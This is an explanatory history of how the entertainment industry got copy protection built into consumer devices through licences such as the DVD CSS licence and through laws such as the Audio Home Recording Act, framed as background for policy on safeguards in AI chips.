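# How the entertainment industry got copy protection built into consumer hardware, and what that suggests for safeguards in AI chips

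## What the studios needed from device makers

Copy protection is any technical measure that stops or limits the copying of a film, broadcast or recording. Since the 1980s, film and music companies have tried to get such measures into video recorders, disc players, televisions and personal computers, which other companies design and sell. They negotiated private licences, lobbied Congress, petitioned a regulator and put secret keys into hardware, with very different results. Governments and researchers who now want AI chips to verify or enforce rules about how the chips are used are in much the same position, because they do not make the chips.

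### The Betamax decision

The studios first turned to the courts. In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home recorder that could tape television programmes. They wanted damages from Sony and an order that would either stop future sales or force Sony to make the machine unable to record copyrighted broadcasts, which amounts to copy protection by court order. They sought nothing from the viewers who did the taping. A trial court ruled for Sony in 1979, but an appeals court sided with the studios in 1981. The U.S. Supreme Court finally ruled for Sony, by five votes to four, in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

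The majority borrowed a rule from patent law. A company that sells copying equipment is not liable for its customers' infringements if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax qualified because most owners used it for time-shifting, which meant recording a programme to watch once, later. In the studios' own survey, 75.4% of owners recorded for that purpose half or most of the time. The majority held that time-shifting was lawful even without the studios' permission. Universal and Disney together accounted for well under 10% of programming, and many other rights holders, including the big sports leagues and the producer of a popular children's programme, had no objection to home taping. The majority reasoned that holding Sony liable would give copyright owners control over a product that copyright does not cover, and that Congress should write any new rules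 that new machines required.

Makers can still lose this protection if they encourage infringement. Grokster, a distributor of file-sharing software, lost in the Supreme Court in 2005 because it had actively done so. On 25 March 2026, the Court limited contributory liability to companies that induce infringement or tailor their service to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A studio that wants a general-purpose recorder redesigned therefore has little to gain from suing its maker, and needs either the maker's agreement or a government order.

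### From disc to recorder

*Technical Protection Measures* (Marks and Turnbull, 1999) gave the standard explanation of why studios needed device makers. Marks was a lawyer at Time Warner and Turnbull was counsel to Matsushita, the electronics company behind the Panasonic brand, so they spoke from two sides of the negotiations. A film earns money only when people watch it, and they watch it on machines the studio does not control. A disc is worthless if no machine can open it, and a "do not copy" mark gives no protection if recorders ignore it. Protection therefore has to be what the paper calls "bilateral", with the studio applying it and the device responding.

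And one cooperative device is not enough. Take a film on a DVD, which a household plays on a television with a recorder attached.

The film on a DVD is encrypted, or scrambled so that only a device with the right secret key can show it. Copying the scrambled data is of little use, because the keys are in an area of the disc that an unlicensed drive cannot normally read. The player decrypts the film and then decompresses it. Between those two steps the film is unscrambled but still small enough for a home computer to store, so this is the best point to copy it. Users can tap some of a personal computer's internal connections, so the DVD licence forbade computer makers to send the film over those connections in this form.

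A digital cable carrying unscrambled video would give a perfect copy to any device plugged into the other end. *An Overview of Multimedia Content Protection in Consumer Electronics Devices* (Eskicioglu and Delp, 2001) describes how the industries dealt with this. The first players had no digital video output. Later players could have one if they re-encrypted the film under a second system before sending it out. A licensed digital television holds the keys to that second system and unscrambles the picture for display, but it must not pass the unscrambled picture on to another machine.

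The recorder needs a third system, because one unprotected link defeats the protection on the others. Where the rules allow a copy, the recorder must encrypt that copy too, or it would become the unprotected source of all later copies. Eskicioglu and Delp date the three systems to 1997, 1998 and 1999, and a different body licensed each one.

Analogue connections remained a gap in copy protection for years. Televisions already in people's homes accepted only an analogue signal, so DVD players had to supply one, and an analogue signal cannot carry the disc's encryption. Players added a distortion, developed by Macrovision, that disrupts the recording circuits of an ordinary videocassette recorder but leaves the picture watchable. The distortion may not have the same effect on a device that converts analogue video back into digital files. The ordinary analogue connection to a computer monitor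 had no accepted protection, and the DVD licence allowed it only because so many people already owned such monitors. The studios used the term "analog hole" for this gap, in which protected digital video goes out as analogue, loses its protection, and comes back as an unprotected digital file.

### Flags and encryption

Two kinds of protection appear in this chain, and they give the studios very different amounts of power over device makers.

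A copy-control flag is a marker sent with the content that says whether anyone may copy it. One example is the Serial Copy Management System, which record companies and electronics makers agreed on in 1989 for digital music. The flags on an original permit copying. A recorder changes the flags on any copy it makes, and a recorder that later detects the changed flags is supposed to block further copying. Personal computers were never part of this system. Marks and Turnbull describe computers as failing to "look for" the flags more than overriding them.

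The Content Scramble System (CSS) protects DVDs by encrypting the film. A device can play the film only if its maker deliberately designed it to decrypt the disc with a secret key.

Encryption can often be enforced through contracts, while flags tend to need a mandate, a legal requirement that every device of a given kind contain a given function. A company that wants to sell DVD players needs decryption keys, and to get them it must sign a licence that also contains the copying rules. Recorder makers need nothing from the flag's designers. Their products work just as well without a flag detector, and many buyers will prefer them that way, so a maker that honours the flag voluntarily risks losing sales to one that doesn't.

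Encryption has this advantage only if the content is scrambled before it leaves the studio, which was never true of music CDs. Somebody also has to stop outsiders from building players with stolen keys. For that, the industry relied on the anti-circumvention statute of 1998, which expressly left makers free to ignore flags. The advantage also ends once the content is decrypted, so the analogue output remains a problem.

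Engineers tried to improve the flag with a watermark, which hides the marker inside the picture itself. A watermark is harder to strip out and can survive conversion to analogue, but a device still has to look for it. The MPAA, the studios' trade association, acknowledged in its *Content Protection Status Report II* (2002) that closing the gap would take a government mandate requiring all analogue-to-digital converters to recognise and obey the watermark. Even the preliminary step of choosing a watermark for DVD players failed that summer. The body that licenses CSS required unanimity, and its two directors from the computer industry voted no, according to the MPAA's *Content Protection Status Report III* (2002).

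The flag that cable companies put on the analogue outputs of their set-top boxes had the same weakness. Next TV's *Fire In the 'Analog Hole'* reported that the flag did nothing if the connected television failed to recognise it. Licensing bodies later limited the outputs themselves. Terms announced by 4C Entity, which licenses protection for recordable discs and memory cards, restricted analogue video output from participating players and recorders made after 31 December 2013, with an exception for one older recording format.

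A flag can also be combined with encryption. The system that protects content sent over digital cables between home devices marks each stream with one of four settings: copy never, copy one generation, no more copies, or copy freely. The keys depend on the setting, so anyone who tampers with it can no longer unscramble the film. This avoids the computer makers' objection to searching for flags, since a computer has to process the encryption anyway to use the film.

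### Keys, licences and old machines

The licence for HDCP, a system that Intel developed to protect the connection between a player and a screen, is an example of such an arrangement. Under the *HDCP License Agreement* (2024), the licensing company, Digital Content Protection, issues each manufacturer with device keys, which are secret numbers for use inside its products. An HDCP product does not work without a set of these keys.

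The licence is the contract that comes with the keys, and its obligations fall into two groups. One group, the compliance rules, governs what a device may do with unlocked content, such as which outputs it may send the content to. Without these rules, a legitimate player with the right key could send the film through an unprotected output.

Robustness rules set how hard it must be to extract the keys or the content from a device. HDCP wording collected in Law Insider's *Common use of Cannot be defeated Clause in Contracts* requires a device to withstand attacks with screwdrivers, jumpers, clips and soldering irons, as well as affordable specialist tools such as debuggers and decompilers.

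Keys still leak, and a manufacturer cannot easily replace a secret inside a machine it has already sold. The usual remedy is revocation, which stops the compromised machine from playing new content or working with other devices. Eskicioglu and Delp explain that, for the digital cable system, the licensing body publishes a list of compromised devices, which travels on new discs, through broadcasts, or from one device to another.

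The installed base, meaning the devices people already own, limits all of this. Record companies could not start encrypting CDs, because the discs would not have played on existing CD players. They also could not protect the CDs they had already sold. Marks and Turnbull concluded that the ideal time to add protection is when a new format launches, before anyone owns a player. DVD offered such an opportunity, but DVD players still needed an analogue output to work with old televisions.

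### Three industries with different stakes

Film and music companies had the most to lose from copying. Analogue tapes get worse with each generation of copies, but digital copies stay perfect, and the internet let every household distribute them. Michael Eisner, who ran Disney, told senators in 2002 that films were being stolen and copied around the world before the first ticket was sold. In a 1999 list of requirements, which Eskicioglu and Delp reproduce, the studios asked that digital video never be sent unscrambled and that every video input check for a watermark. The studios had bargaining power because they could keep their films off a new format. Music companies had less because their catalogue was already out on unprotected CDs.

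Consumer electronics makers wanted something new to sell. The market for videocassette recorders was mature, and DVD players would have had little appeal without Hollywood films. They weighed this against the cost of decryption circuits and the risk of annoying customers who were used to recording television. In their own 1999 list, they asked for low complexity and for buyers to be free to record programmes for later and play lawful recordings at a friend's house. They also resisted mandates. TWICE reported that Gary Shapiro, head of their American trade association, called a proposed law on the analogue gap "a bad solution in search of a problem".

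DVD gave computer companies a way into home entertainment, but they needed it less than the electronics makers did. They also had more to fear from a flag, because a general-purpose computer handles every kind of data and would have had to screen all of it. Intel's chief executive told the Senate that solutions come best through a "voluntary, consensual process" (Barrett, *Testimony of Mr. Craig R. Barrett*, 2002). Ernest Hollings, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had questioned technology companies' motives at a hearing two weeks earlier (*Protecting Content in a Digital Age*, printed 2006). He said that some profited from equipment that enabled piracy, and that others sold protection systems of their own that a single standard would wipe out. Both suspicions seem reasonable, but neither refutes the engineering objection to screening every stream.

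### Keeping honest people honest

The negotiators who produced the DVD licence aimed only to "keep honest people honest". That meant making it difficult for an ordinary consumer with normal home equipment to copy a film, and preventing easy workarounds from becoming widely available. They explicitly did not try to stop professional pirates. Marks and Turnbull explained that dedicated hackers would always find a way in, and that there were economic limits on how strong the protection in a consumer product could be.

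This aim made agreement possible because it kept the cost to manufacturers low. But it relied on a distinction that was already weakening. According to the same paper, a consumer with a few thousand dollars of home equipment could make and distribute unlimited copies. Once one capable person puts an unprotected copy online, honest people can download it without breaking any protection themselves. In late 2002 the MPAA found more than 560 million files available at one moment on a single file-sharing network, KaZaA.

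## The DVD licence: agreement among three industries

The studios first planned to protect DVDs through legislation. In the spring of 1996, the trade associations of the studios and the consumer electronics makers showed the computer industry a draft bill. It would have required every device that could record films digitally to look for copy-control flags and respond to them, whether the film came from a disc or a broadcast. The computer companies rejected it "unanimously, immediately, and forcefully", according to Marks and Turnbull. They objected that government should have no part in designing computers, that the scheme would cripple their machines, and that flags were too insecure to be worth any special effort.

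The computer companies had the leverage to refuse. In 1994 and 1995 two camps, one around Toshiba and Warner and the other around Sony and Philips, had been promoting incompatible discs, and both wanted their disc to work in computers too. According to TWICE, a group of computer companies chaired by Alan Bell of IBM used this to push the camps into a single format, at one point by signalling that IBM was ready to back one side. The unified specification came out in December 1995, and Toshiba announced players for September 1996. By spring 1996 the electronics makers had a launch date but no assurance of films, because the studios would not release any without copy protection.

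### Six months of meetings

The three industries set up two groups, one for policy and one for technology. The policy group met several times but found no law that all three could accept. The technical group, which grew out of the earlier computer-industry group, became the Copy Protection Technical Working Group, according to *DVD copy protection issues* (Wehrenberg, 1999). It met almost weekly from the first week of May to mid-July, and people came from the United States, Japan and Europe to nearly every meeting.

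The computer companies insisted on encryption. Unlike a flag rule, encryption imposes requirements only on machines that play the film. A computer without keys can store or forward the scrambled data like any other file. The electronics makers resisted at first because decryption would add cost and complexity to their players.

Matsushita and Toshiba broke the deadlock with a new proposal. They had designed a scrambling method for DVD that suited consumer players and met the computer industry's demand for encryption. A private licence would contain the rules against copying. The two companies presented the proposal first to the consortium behind the DVD format and then, in mid-July, to the whole working group.

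Refining the scrambling took another three months. Matsushita and Toshiba, which made chips, had designed it to run on chips. Computer companies wanted to play films in software, but found that decrypting a disc would take all or nearly all of a standard personal computer's processing power. Several of them signed confidentiality agreements and adapted the design. The group agreed that the revised version, the Content Scramble System (CSS), still protected films well enough against copying by consumers. Three years later, programmers broke CSS through one of the software players.

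Computer companies also objected to a ban on all copying, because a computer has to hold a few seconds of film in memory to play it, and that counts as a copy. The drafters therefore changed the licence's wording to ban only "unauthorized" copying, according to the *Memorandum & Order* (2009) that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in a later dispute over the licence.

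The working group endorsed CSS on 29 October 1996. It could not adopt anything or bind anyone, but Matsushita had learned from the group's open discussions what the three industries would sign. Matsushita produced an interim licence within days. Hoy told a California court that licensing began on about 31 October (*Reply Decl. of John J. Hoy*, 2000). A fuller licence took many more months to negotiate, and the text Hoy gave the court is dated November 1997.

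Copy protection was a condition of the studios' support for DVD, but it was not enough to secure that support. Players reached American shops in February 1997, and Warner released the first films a month later. Disney and Universal waited until the autumn, and Paramount and Fox until August 1998. According to TWICE, films from all the major studios were available nationally only from spring 1999. Studios worried about their videotape sales, and many objected to paying Warner royalties of a few cents a disc.

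### Why a contract was enough

No law required anyone to sign the licence. Manufacturers signed because people bought DVD players to watch Hollywood films, which the studios scrambled, and Matsushita gave the keys only to companies that accepted the contract. The studios were also free to release unscrambled discs or use another system. The retailer Circuit City offered a competing pay-per-view disc called Divx, but closed it in June 1999 after a year on the market.

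The contract relied on ordinary private law. Matsushita and Toshiba had filed patent applications on CSS and kept its keys and algorithms as trade secrets, so a company needed their permission to build a player. Congress passed the anti-circumvention statute only in 1998, after players had been on sale for more than a year. Marks and Turnbull nevertheless doubted that the contract could survive without such a statute. If outsiders could lawfully crack the system and sell unlicensed players, manufacturers would have little reason to accept restrictions that didn't bind their competitors.

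### What makers agreed to

The licence listed the connections a player could have. Standard analogue video outputs had to carry Macrovision's distortion where it applied, and certain connections also had to carry copy-control flags. Players could not have digital outputs until the industries agreed on a way to protect them. HDCP later became one of the permitted methods.

Inside a computer, the ban on sending decrypted video over connections that users could tap applied only while the video was still compressed, because decompressed files were too big for most people to handle. The drafters knew this would not last, so they included a requirement to protect decompressed video once home users could easily compress it again. Stand-alone players were initially exempt from the rules on internal connections, since few people open up a DVD player and alter it, but the licensor planned to extend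 the rules to them.

The contract allowed the industries to tighten the rules over time. Each product had to meet the specification in force on the day it was made. Licensees had eighteen months to adopt an ordinary change. The presumed limit for an emergency change was 60 days, unless the change required a material redesign. Every change had to apply to all licensees without discrimination. Changes did not affect players already sold, but the industries could correct mistakes in new ones without going back to a legislature.

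The robustness rules covered attacks with consumers' own tools and with programs written for the purpose. Software players had to hide the keys and algorithms in their code. The industries argued over how much protection this required, and some licensees failed to provide it. The secrecy rules were much more exact. A licensee had to store the most sensitive papers in a locked safe at a secure location, and authorised staff had to sign in and out. No more than three employees per licence category could see the keys. Each material breach of confidentiality could cost the company $1 million. But the keys that leaked in 1999 came from a software player that anyone could install at home, so the rules on storing papers could not have prevented the leak.

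Matsushita charged no royalties, only an administration fee of 1 million yen for each category of product. By November 2000 the licensing body that succeeded it was charging $15,000 a year per category, according to DVD CCA's *News Archive*. These fees were small for an electronics company but much harder for volunteers writing free software to afford. As of January 2000 nobody had taken a licence for a player that ran on Linux, the free operating system, although Hoy said that anyone willing to accept the standard terms could have one. The offer was of little use to the people most likely to want it, because a free player with published source code could hardly have kept its keys hidden.

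The studios did not own CSS, so the drafters gave them a separate right to enforce the contract. Any licensed studio that had released a film on DVD could seek an injunction, but not damages, to stop a maker from breaking the main obligations. Device makers received a narrower version of this right. The licensor also could not relax the terms for a favoured company if that would seriously weaken the system's security or the studios' right to sue. Marks and Turnbull reported that the threat of studio lawsuits was a credible deterrent.

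### Region control and other additions

Some of the terms had little to do with copying. The clearest example is region control, which stops a disc sold in one part of the world from playing on a machine sold in another. Studios often released a film in the northern hemisphere in July and in the southern hemisphere the following January. By then the DVD was on sale in the north, and imports could hurt the cinema release in the south. The rights to a film were also often held by different companies in different countries. An imported disc is a genuine copy that somebody has paid for, so the studios were protecting their release schedule and their distribution contracts.

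The studios could insist on region control because players needed the CSS keys to decrypt the film. Computer makers objected that they moved products between markets as demand required, so they did not know where a drive would end up when they built it. After weeks of discussion, the working group agreed to let a computer's owner change the region up to 25 times, with a simpler software setting for the first machines. The CSS licence then made region control compulsory for every player maker.

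Region control worked badly at first. Marks and Turnbull admitted that people widely ignored it in 1998 and early 1999 because some players were so easy to alter. Compliance improved once licensees paid more attention and more discs coded for other regions came out. Buyers had a better reason to defeat region control than to copy a film, since region control stopped them from watching discs they owned. Manufacturers had no obvious interest in making it strong.

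Another provision mainly served the manufacturers. Every licensee promised not to sue the others over patents they could not implement CSS without infringing. If they could avoid a patent only at significant commercial cost, its owner had to offer licences on reasonable terms. This kept the system cheap and removed the risk that one signatory would later demand royalties from the rest.

### The DVD Copy Control Association

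The interim licence provided for an independent body to take over from Matsushita. The industries created that body, the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), in December 1998 as a Delaware non-profit, according to a page hosted by Stanford University. It became the sole licensor of CSS and still issues licences.

An interim board ran the association until the end of July 2002, when a new board of twelve took over. The certificate of incorporation gave film companies five seats, electronics makers three and computer makers three, with one director at large. No industry had a majority, and the two hardware industries together held half the seats. Getting the board to add a protection was hard; the interim board had ended its term without choosing a watermark, and in October 2005 the association was again inviting companies to propose one.

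Kaleidescape, a company the association sued, said that the six major studios and the largest electronics and computer companies controlled the association. The trade columnist Jacobson complained in *DVD CCA Is an Innovation-Stifling Cartel* that it disclosed neither its bylaws nor the names of its directors. The certificate reserved no seat for people who buy players.

Companies that had not taken part in the 1996 and 1997 negotiations had to accept the licence without changing any of its terms if they wanted to enter the market. More than 300 had done so by 2009. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that applicants could read the standard contract and the procedural rules beforehand, but received the technical specifications only after signing.

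### Enforcing the contract against Kaleidescape

The association nearly lost its most important contract case because licensees signed before they saw the specifications. Kaleidescape held a CSS licence and sold a home film server. Owners loaded each DVD onto the server's hard disks once and could then watch the film without the disc. The copies stayed scrambled, and the design prevented further copying. The cheapest system cost $27,000 when the dispute began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kaleidescape escapes* (2007), so customers were unlikely to be trying to avoid paying for films.

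The association sued Kaleidescape in December 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). It argued that the licence allowed playback only with the disc in the machine, but this argument relied on a document called the General Specifications, which Kaleidescape had received after signing. In March 2007, after a seven-day trial, Judge Leslie Nichols of the Santa Clara Superior Court ruled for Kaleidescape. The judge held that the document was not part of the contract and that, even if it had been, the association had not shown the irreparable harm needed for an injunction, Courthouse News reported.

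An appeals court reversed this in August 2009. Kaleidescape had signed the licence knowing that it would have to build to the association's specifications, so they bound it. The court did not decide whether the server broke the specifications, and their wording left that unclear. According to one passage, CSS "is intended to prevent casual users from the unauthorized copying" of discs. Installation International's *Kaleidescape vs DVDCCA* reports that Kaleidescape read this as background that imposed no duty.

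A second trial judge, William Monahan, disagreed. In March 2012 he found that Kaleidescape had breached the licence by using CSS to make permanent copies that played without the disc, and he issued a permanent injunction. Kaleidescape appealed, then settled in 2014. According to the DVD CCA, the injunction took effect on 30 November that year, almost ten years after the lawsuit began.

RealNetworks, a streaming software company, took the 2007 ruling as a sign that such copying was legal. It used Kaleidescape's server as the "blueprint" for RealDVD, a $29.99 program that saved DVDs to a hard drive. One of its executives wrote in an internal email that the CSS licence had "failed to state that the disk must be present in the drive". RealDVD went on sale on 30 September 2008. Three days later a federal court halted sales with a temporary order, and in 2010 RealNetworks accepted a permanent ban.

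The studios were parties to that case, and they relied on the anti-circumvention statute as well as the contract. This probably explains part of the difference in speed, although a cheap program that could also copy rented discs was a more urgent threat than a $27,000 server. The association eventually won against Kaleidescape on the contract alone, but its case would have been much easier if the licence had explicitly required the disc to be in the drive. The litigation could reach only a company that had signed the licence. By then, people had for years been making unscrambled copies with DeCSS, the program that grew out of the 1999 break.

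### The music industry's larger coalition

The record companies tried to repeat the DVD agreement with far more participants. In 1998 MP3 files, which compress a song enough to send it over the internet, began to spread widely. The record companies sued over the first portable MP3 player and lost. Meanwhile they and their trade associations created the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) and invited electronics and computer companies to join for $10,000 each. About 150 companies had joined by late 1999.

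The group was well organised and worked quickly at first. Major record companies made up most of the board of the foundation that administered it, but the board could not overrule the full membership on the content of the standard. Decisions needed "substantial consensus" in each affected industry. A working group on portable players met about twice a month and published a first standard in July 1999.

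Under that standard, a compliant player would accept any music file during the first phase, including an unauthorised copy. Once a song was in the system, the player would limit further copying and keep the song from going back to the internet. In the second phase, new releases would carry a watermark that made players reject them until the owners installed an upgrade. Owners who did not upgrade could still play everything else. The record companies hoped that compliant players would gradually crowd out the others.

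That did not happen, and SDMI suspended its work in 2001 without a second-phase standard. The plan gave manufacturers little in return for complying. A DVD player without keys could not show the studios' films, but a music player that ignored SDMI could still play MP3 files. People could make those files from CDs they already owned, and the record companies were still selling new music on unprotected CDs.

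The companies understood some of this weakness. The licence for the first watermark required record companies to let buyers make at least one copy of any recording, because people were used to copying music for the car or jogging. DVD-Audio, a planned disc format for music, had similar rules for the same reason. Its negotiators expected a total ban to drive away buyers and invite constant attempts to break the system. The studios had been able to forbid all copying of DVDs partly because nobody yet had a habit of copying them.

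### Licence or law

For DVD, the industries tried both a bill and a licence in the same year, with largely the same people. Congress did not pass the bill, while the licence was ready in about six months. The licence suited the computer makers because it imposed duties only on products that decrypted films, and because their engineers could rework the technology before the companies accepted it. The same contract could also cover a factory in Japan and a software company in California, whereas an act of Congress would have governed only what companies made or sold in the United States. Every signatory accepted the jurisdiction of California's courts.

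But a licence binds only companies that need what the licensor has. A recorder with an analogue input could copy a film without any DVD keys, so the studios couldn't use the licence to control its maker. A law can bind that company too, so compliant manufacturers don't lose sales to those that ignore the rules. Lawmakers also have to defend their bills in public, and members of Congress might well have asked why a measure against copying should stop people from watching imported discs. In the working group, by contrast, the computer makers' main concern about region control was how to ship their products.

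The DVD and SDMI cases suggest that a licence works only if whoever wants the safeguard controls something manufacturers badly want and cannot get elsewhere, and can technically withhold it from those who do not sign. SDMI had far more members than the group that wrote the DVD licence, but it had nothing like this to withhold. Timing matters for the same reason, because unprotected products already on the market give manufacturers an alternative. Compliance also has to cost less than access is worth, which the DVD licensors helped to ensure with low fees and the patent promises. The cases also suggest that a law is needed to deal with outsiders who obtain the keys without signing, and that the important duties should be in the text companies read before they sign.

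The film studios met these conditions for disc players in 1996, but not for recorders and other devices that could copy a film without the keys. They went back to Congress about those devices.

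## Asking Congress for a mandate

Congress has twice required manufacturers to build in copy protection, for digital music recorders in 1992 and videocassette recorders in 1998. Two broader bills, introduced in 2002 and 2005, would have covered computers as well, but neither came to a vote.

### The Audio Home Recording Act

The first mandate came from a dispute over digital audio tape, which let people make perfect copies of CDs at home. The record companies' 1989 agreement with electronics makers on the Serial Copy Management System paid songwriters nothing. Songwriters led by the lyricist Sammy Cahn sued Sony on behalf of about 40,000 copyright owners, arguing that people would use its recorders overwhelmingly to infringe copyright. The suit ended in July 1991, when the trade associations of the electronics makers, record companies and music publishers announced a compromise.

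They took that compromise to Congress. In remarks on the *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*, Representative Cardiss Collins told the House that the bill adopted a deal that the manufacturers, the recording industry, songwriters and artists had worked out. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 28 October 1992.

The serial copy system relies on two markers in the digital signal that one machine sends to another. The first shows whether anyone asserts copyright in the music. The second shows whether the source is an original, such as a store-bought CD, or a copy. A recorder blocks copying only if the music is marked as both copyrighted and a copy. The owner of a CD could therefore make a hundred tapes from it, but nobody could make a digital copy of any of those tapes on a compliant machine.

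The Act, as printed in *Copyright Law of the United States*, bans the manufacture, import and distribution of home digital audio recorders that lack this system or an equivalent. It does not require record companies to mark their recordings.

The music industry also wanted to be paid, because the system allows unlimited copies from an original. The manufacturer or importer pays 2% of the wholesale price of each recorder, with a minimum of $1 and a usual maximum of $8, and 3% of the wholesale price of blank media. For a recorder with a wholesale price of $300, that is $6. Under the Act's formula, record companies receive about 38% of the money and featured artists about 26%. Songwriters and music publishers, whose side had brought the lawsuit, share a third. The small remainder goes to session musicians and backing singers.

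In return, nobody may sue for copyright infringement over the sale of these recorders and blank media, or over consumers' noncommercial use of them to copy music. The immunity also covers analogue recorders, which are exempt from both the flag and the royalty. This protected manufacturers more firmly than the Betamax decision, which was decided by a single vote and depended on how people used television recorders.

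### Computers and the Diamond Rio

The Act covers a machine only if its recording function is designed or marketed primarily for making digital copies of music for private use. That wording excluded the personal computer. In 1998 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade association, tried to bring Diamond's Rio under the Act. The Rio was a player about the size of an audio cassette that held roughly an hour of music in MP3 files and could receive them only from a computer.

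A federal appeals court ruled against the RIAA on 15 June 1999. Judge O'Scannlain's opinion in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999) held that the Rio did not meet the Act's definition of a covered recorder. A covered recorder must be able to copy a "digital musical recording", either directly or from a transmission such as a radio broadcast. The Act defines such a recording as an object containing only sounds and material incidental to them, such as a CD or tape. The Rio copied from a hard drive, which also contains programs and other data, and it could not record broadcasts.

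The trial court had worried that this reading would make the Act ineffective, since anyone could evade the flag by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain conceded that this might be true, but thought the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". Diamond had produced an affidavit from a participant in the negotiations, who said that excluding computers was part of the bargain and that the computer industry would otherwise have vigorously opposed the bill. This was one litigant's evidence, but the Senate report on the bill had also stated that a typical personal computer would not be covered.

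The flag would have been useless on the Rio anyway. MP3 files generally carried no copyright markers, and a compliant recorder treats unmarked music as an original. A Rio with the serial copy system would have labelled its files as originals, which other compliant machines could have copied without limit. The Rio that Diamond sold could not send its files to another machine.

The U.S. Code still contained the same definitions in 2024. A later court applied them to cars that copy CDs onto a built-in hard drive and again found that the devices fell outside the Act, according to *I'm in Love with My Car and the Digital Audio Recording Device*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

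### Macrovision's signal

The 1998 mandate dealt with analogue video. A videocassette recorder automatically adjusts its recording level to the strength of the incoming signal. Macrovision's distortion, which DVD players also add to their analogue outputs, consists of false pulses in a part of the signal that televisions do not display. The pulses cause the recorder to set the wrong level, so the copy comes out dim and unstable. This works only if the recorder's level control reacts to the pulses, so a manufacturer could use a different circuit and sell a machine that copied protected tapes properly.

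Congress closed off that choice in a subsection of the anti-circumvention statute, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Circumvention of copyright protection systems* (2011). The subsection gave manufacturers 18 months from 28 October 1998, until late April 2000, to make their analogue recorders conform. A recorder conforms if it detects the signal and does not record, or if its recording plays back with a meaningfully distorted picture. Recorders that already made distorted copies therefore needed no new parts. But from 28 October 1998, manufacturers could not redesign a conforming VHS or 8mm model so that it stopped conforming.

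The drafting is unusually specific about which machines it covers. Betamax-format recorders were exempt until 1,000 were sold in the United States in a single year, and 8mm recorders other than camcorders were exempt until 20,000 were. Professional recorders, second-hand machines and anything a camcorder recorded through its lens were exempt altogether.

The statute also limits how copyright owners may use the signal. They may use it to stop people copying prerecorded tapes and discs, or programmes that viewers pay for individually, such as pay-per-view films. On subscription channels, viewers must be able to record a programme, and the signal may block only copies of that recording. Free broadcasts may not carry the signal, so households could go on taping ordinary television, the use at issue in the Betamax case.

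DVD Review's *Macrovision copy protection to become industry standard* reported that Macrovision credited the film, consumer electronics and computer industries with crafting the legislation. The claim is plausible, although Macrovision had good reason to present the rule as a consensus, since Congress had just made its product compulsory. Electronics and computer makers got something in exchange for accepting this specific obligation, because another clause of the statute spares them any general duty to respond to protection measures.

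### The Hollings bill

Senator Ernest Hollings took the opposite approach on 21 March 2002, when he and five co-sponsors introduced the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002). One of its findings was that private agreements had failed because they did not stop other companies from making devices without protection. The DVD licence had the same weakness. To avoid it, the bill covered almost every device.

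The bill defined a "digital media device" as any hardware or software that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form, makes digital works visible or audible, or retrieves them and passes them to something that does. Personal computers and the programs that play music on them both meet that definition.

The bill left the choice of technology first to device makers, copyright owners and consumer groups, who would have had 12 months to agree on a standard, with a progress report from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) after six. The FCC would have turned any agreed standard into a regulation. If the groups failed to agree, it would have begun writing its own standard within 30 days and finished within a year. Either rule would have taken effect a year after publication, and nobody could then have sold a new device that lacked the required protection. Without an agreement, the process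 could have taken a little over three years.

This fallback power would have changed the negotiations. In 1996 the computer companies could stop a mandate by refusing to agree to it. Under the Hollings bill, their refusal would have passed the decision to the FCC, and the studios could have held out for whatever they expected the FCC to give them.

The bill would, however, have barred copyright owners from using the standard to stop viewers recording broadcast, cable or satellite programmes as they aired, for personal use at home. The standard also had to be upgradable and resistant to attack, and any software in it had to be based on open source code, which anyone can read and modify. The open-source requirement is hard to reconcile with the bill's ban on removing or altering the protection. USENIX, an association of computing professionals, published a summary predicting that the bill would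 make open-source players illegal, and probably general-purpose computers too.

Computer companies led the opposition. Intel's chief executive had argued in the Senate for voluntary solutions days before the bill was introduced. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was still calling it the "dreaded" Hollings bill three years later. The bill went to Hollings's own committee, and the Congressional Record index for 2002 has no entry for it after the day it was introduced.

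### The truce of January 2003

The record companies then broke with the film studios. On 14 January 2003, the RIAA and two computer-industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Computer Systems Policy Project, published seven *Technology and Record Company Policy Principles* to guide their lobbying in the new Congress. The three groups' members included Microsoft, Apple, Intel, IBM and the five major record companies.

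Under the sixth principle, protection measures dictated by government were "not practical", but government might enforce "voluntarily developed functional specifications reflecting consensus among affected interests". The 1992 Act came about in much this way. The computer companies were therefore not ruling out every mandate. But the head of the Business Software Alliance was blunter in the joint press release, *Recording, Technology Industries Reach Groundbreaking Agreement on Approach to Digital Content Issues* (2003), saying that government-mandated protection "simply won't work".

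According to the Associated Press's *Music, Tech Groups OK Copyright Plans*, the RIAA would argue against compulsory copy protection in devices, and in return the computer groups would fight bills that broadened consumers' rights to copy. The Associated Press also reported that the deal politically isolated the MPAA, which still wanted mandates.

The record companies had less to gain from a mandate than the studios did. The New York Times suggested in *Music and Computer Companies Agree on Antipiracy Plan* (2003) that the music industry might already have taken its worst losses from digital piracy.

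### The 2005 bill on analogue outputs

The studios' next attempt was narrower and dealt with the analogue hole. Representatives James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers introduced it on 16 December 2005 as the *Digital Transition Content Security Act of 2005*. The bill covered consumer hardware that records analogue video or converts it into digital form, including computer add-ins. It exempted professional equipment, as well as screens that could not be upgraded to record.

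Unlike Hollings, the sponsors named the technology, which had two parts. CGMS-A was a copy-control flag that cable companies were already putting on their analogue outputs. VEIL was a mark in the picture itself that served as a check on the flag. If a device detected the VEIL mark but no flag, it had to treat the flag as stripped out and let the owner watch the programme but not keep a copy.

As in 1998, the permitted restrictions depended on the type of programme:

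- Copyright owners could forbid all copying of prerecorded films and pay-per-view. A recorder could hold this material for up to 90 minutes, long enough to pause a film, and then had to destroy it.
- Viewers could make a first copy of a programme on a subscription channel, but copyright owners could block further copies.
- Copyright owners could not limit the number of copies of a free broadcast, but they could stop people sending it outside the home.

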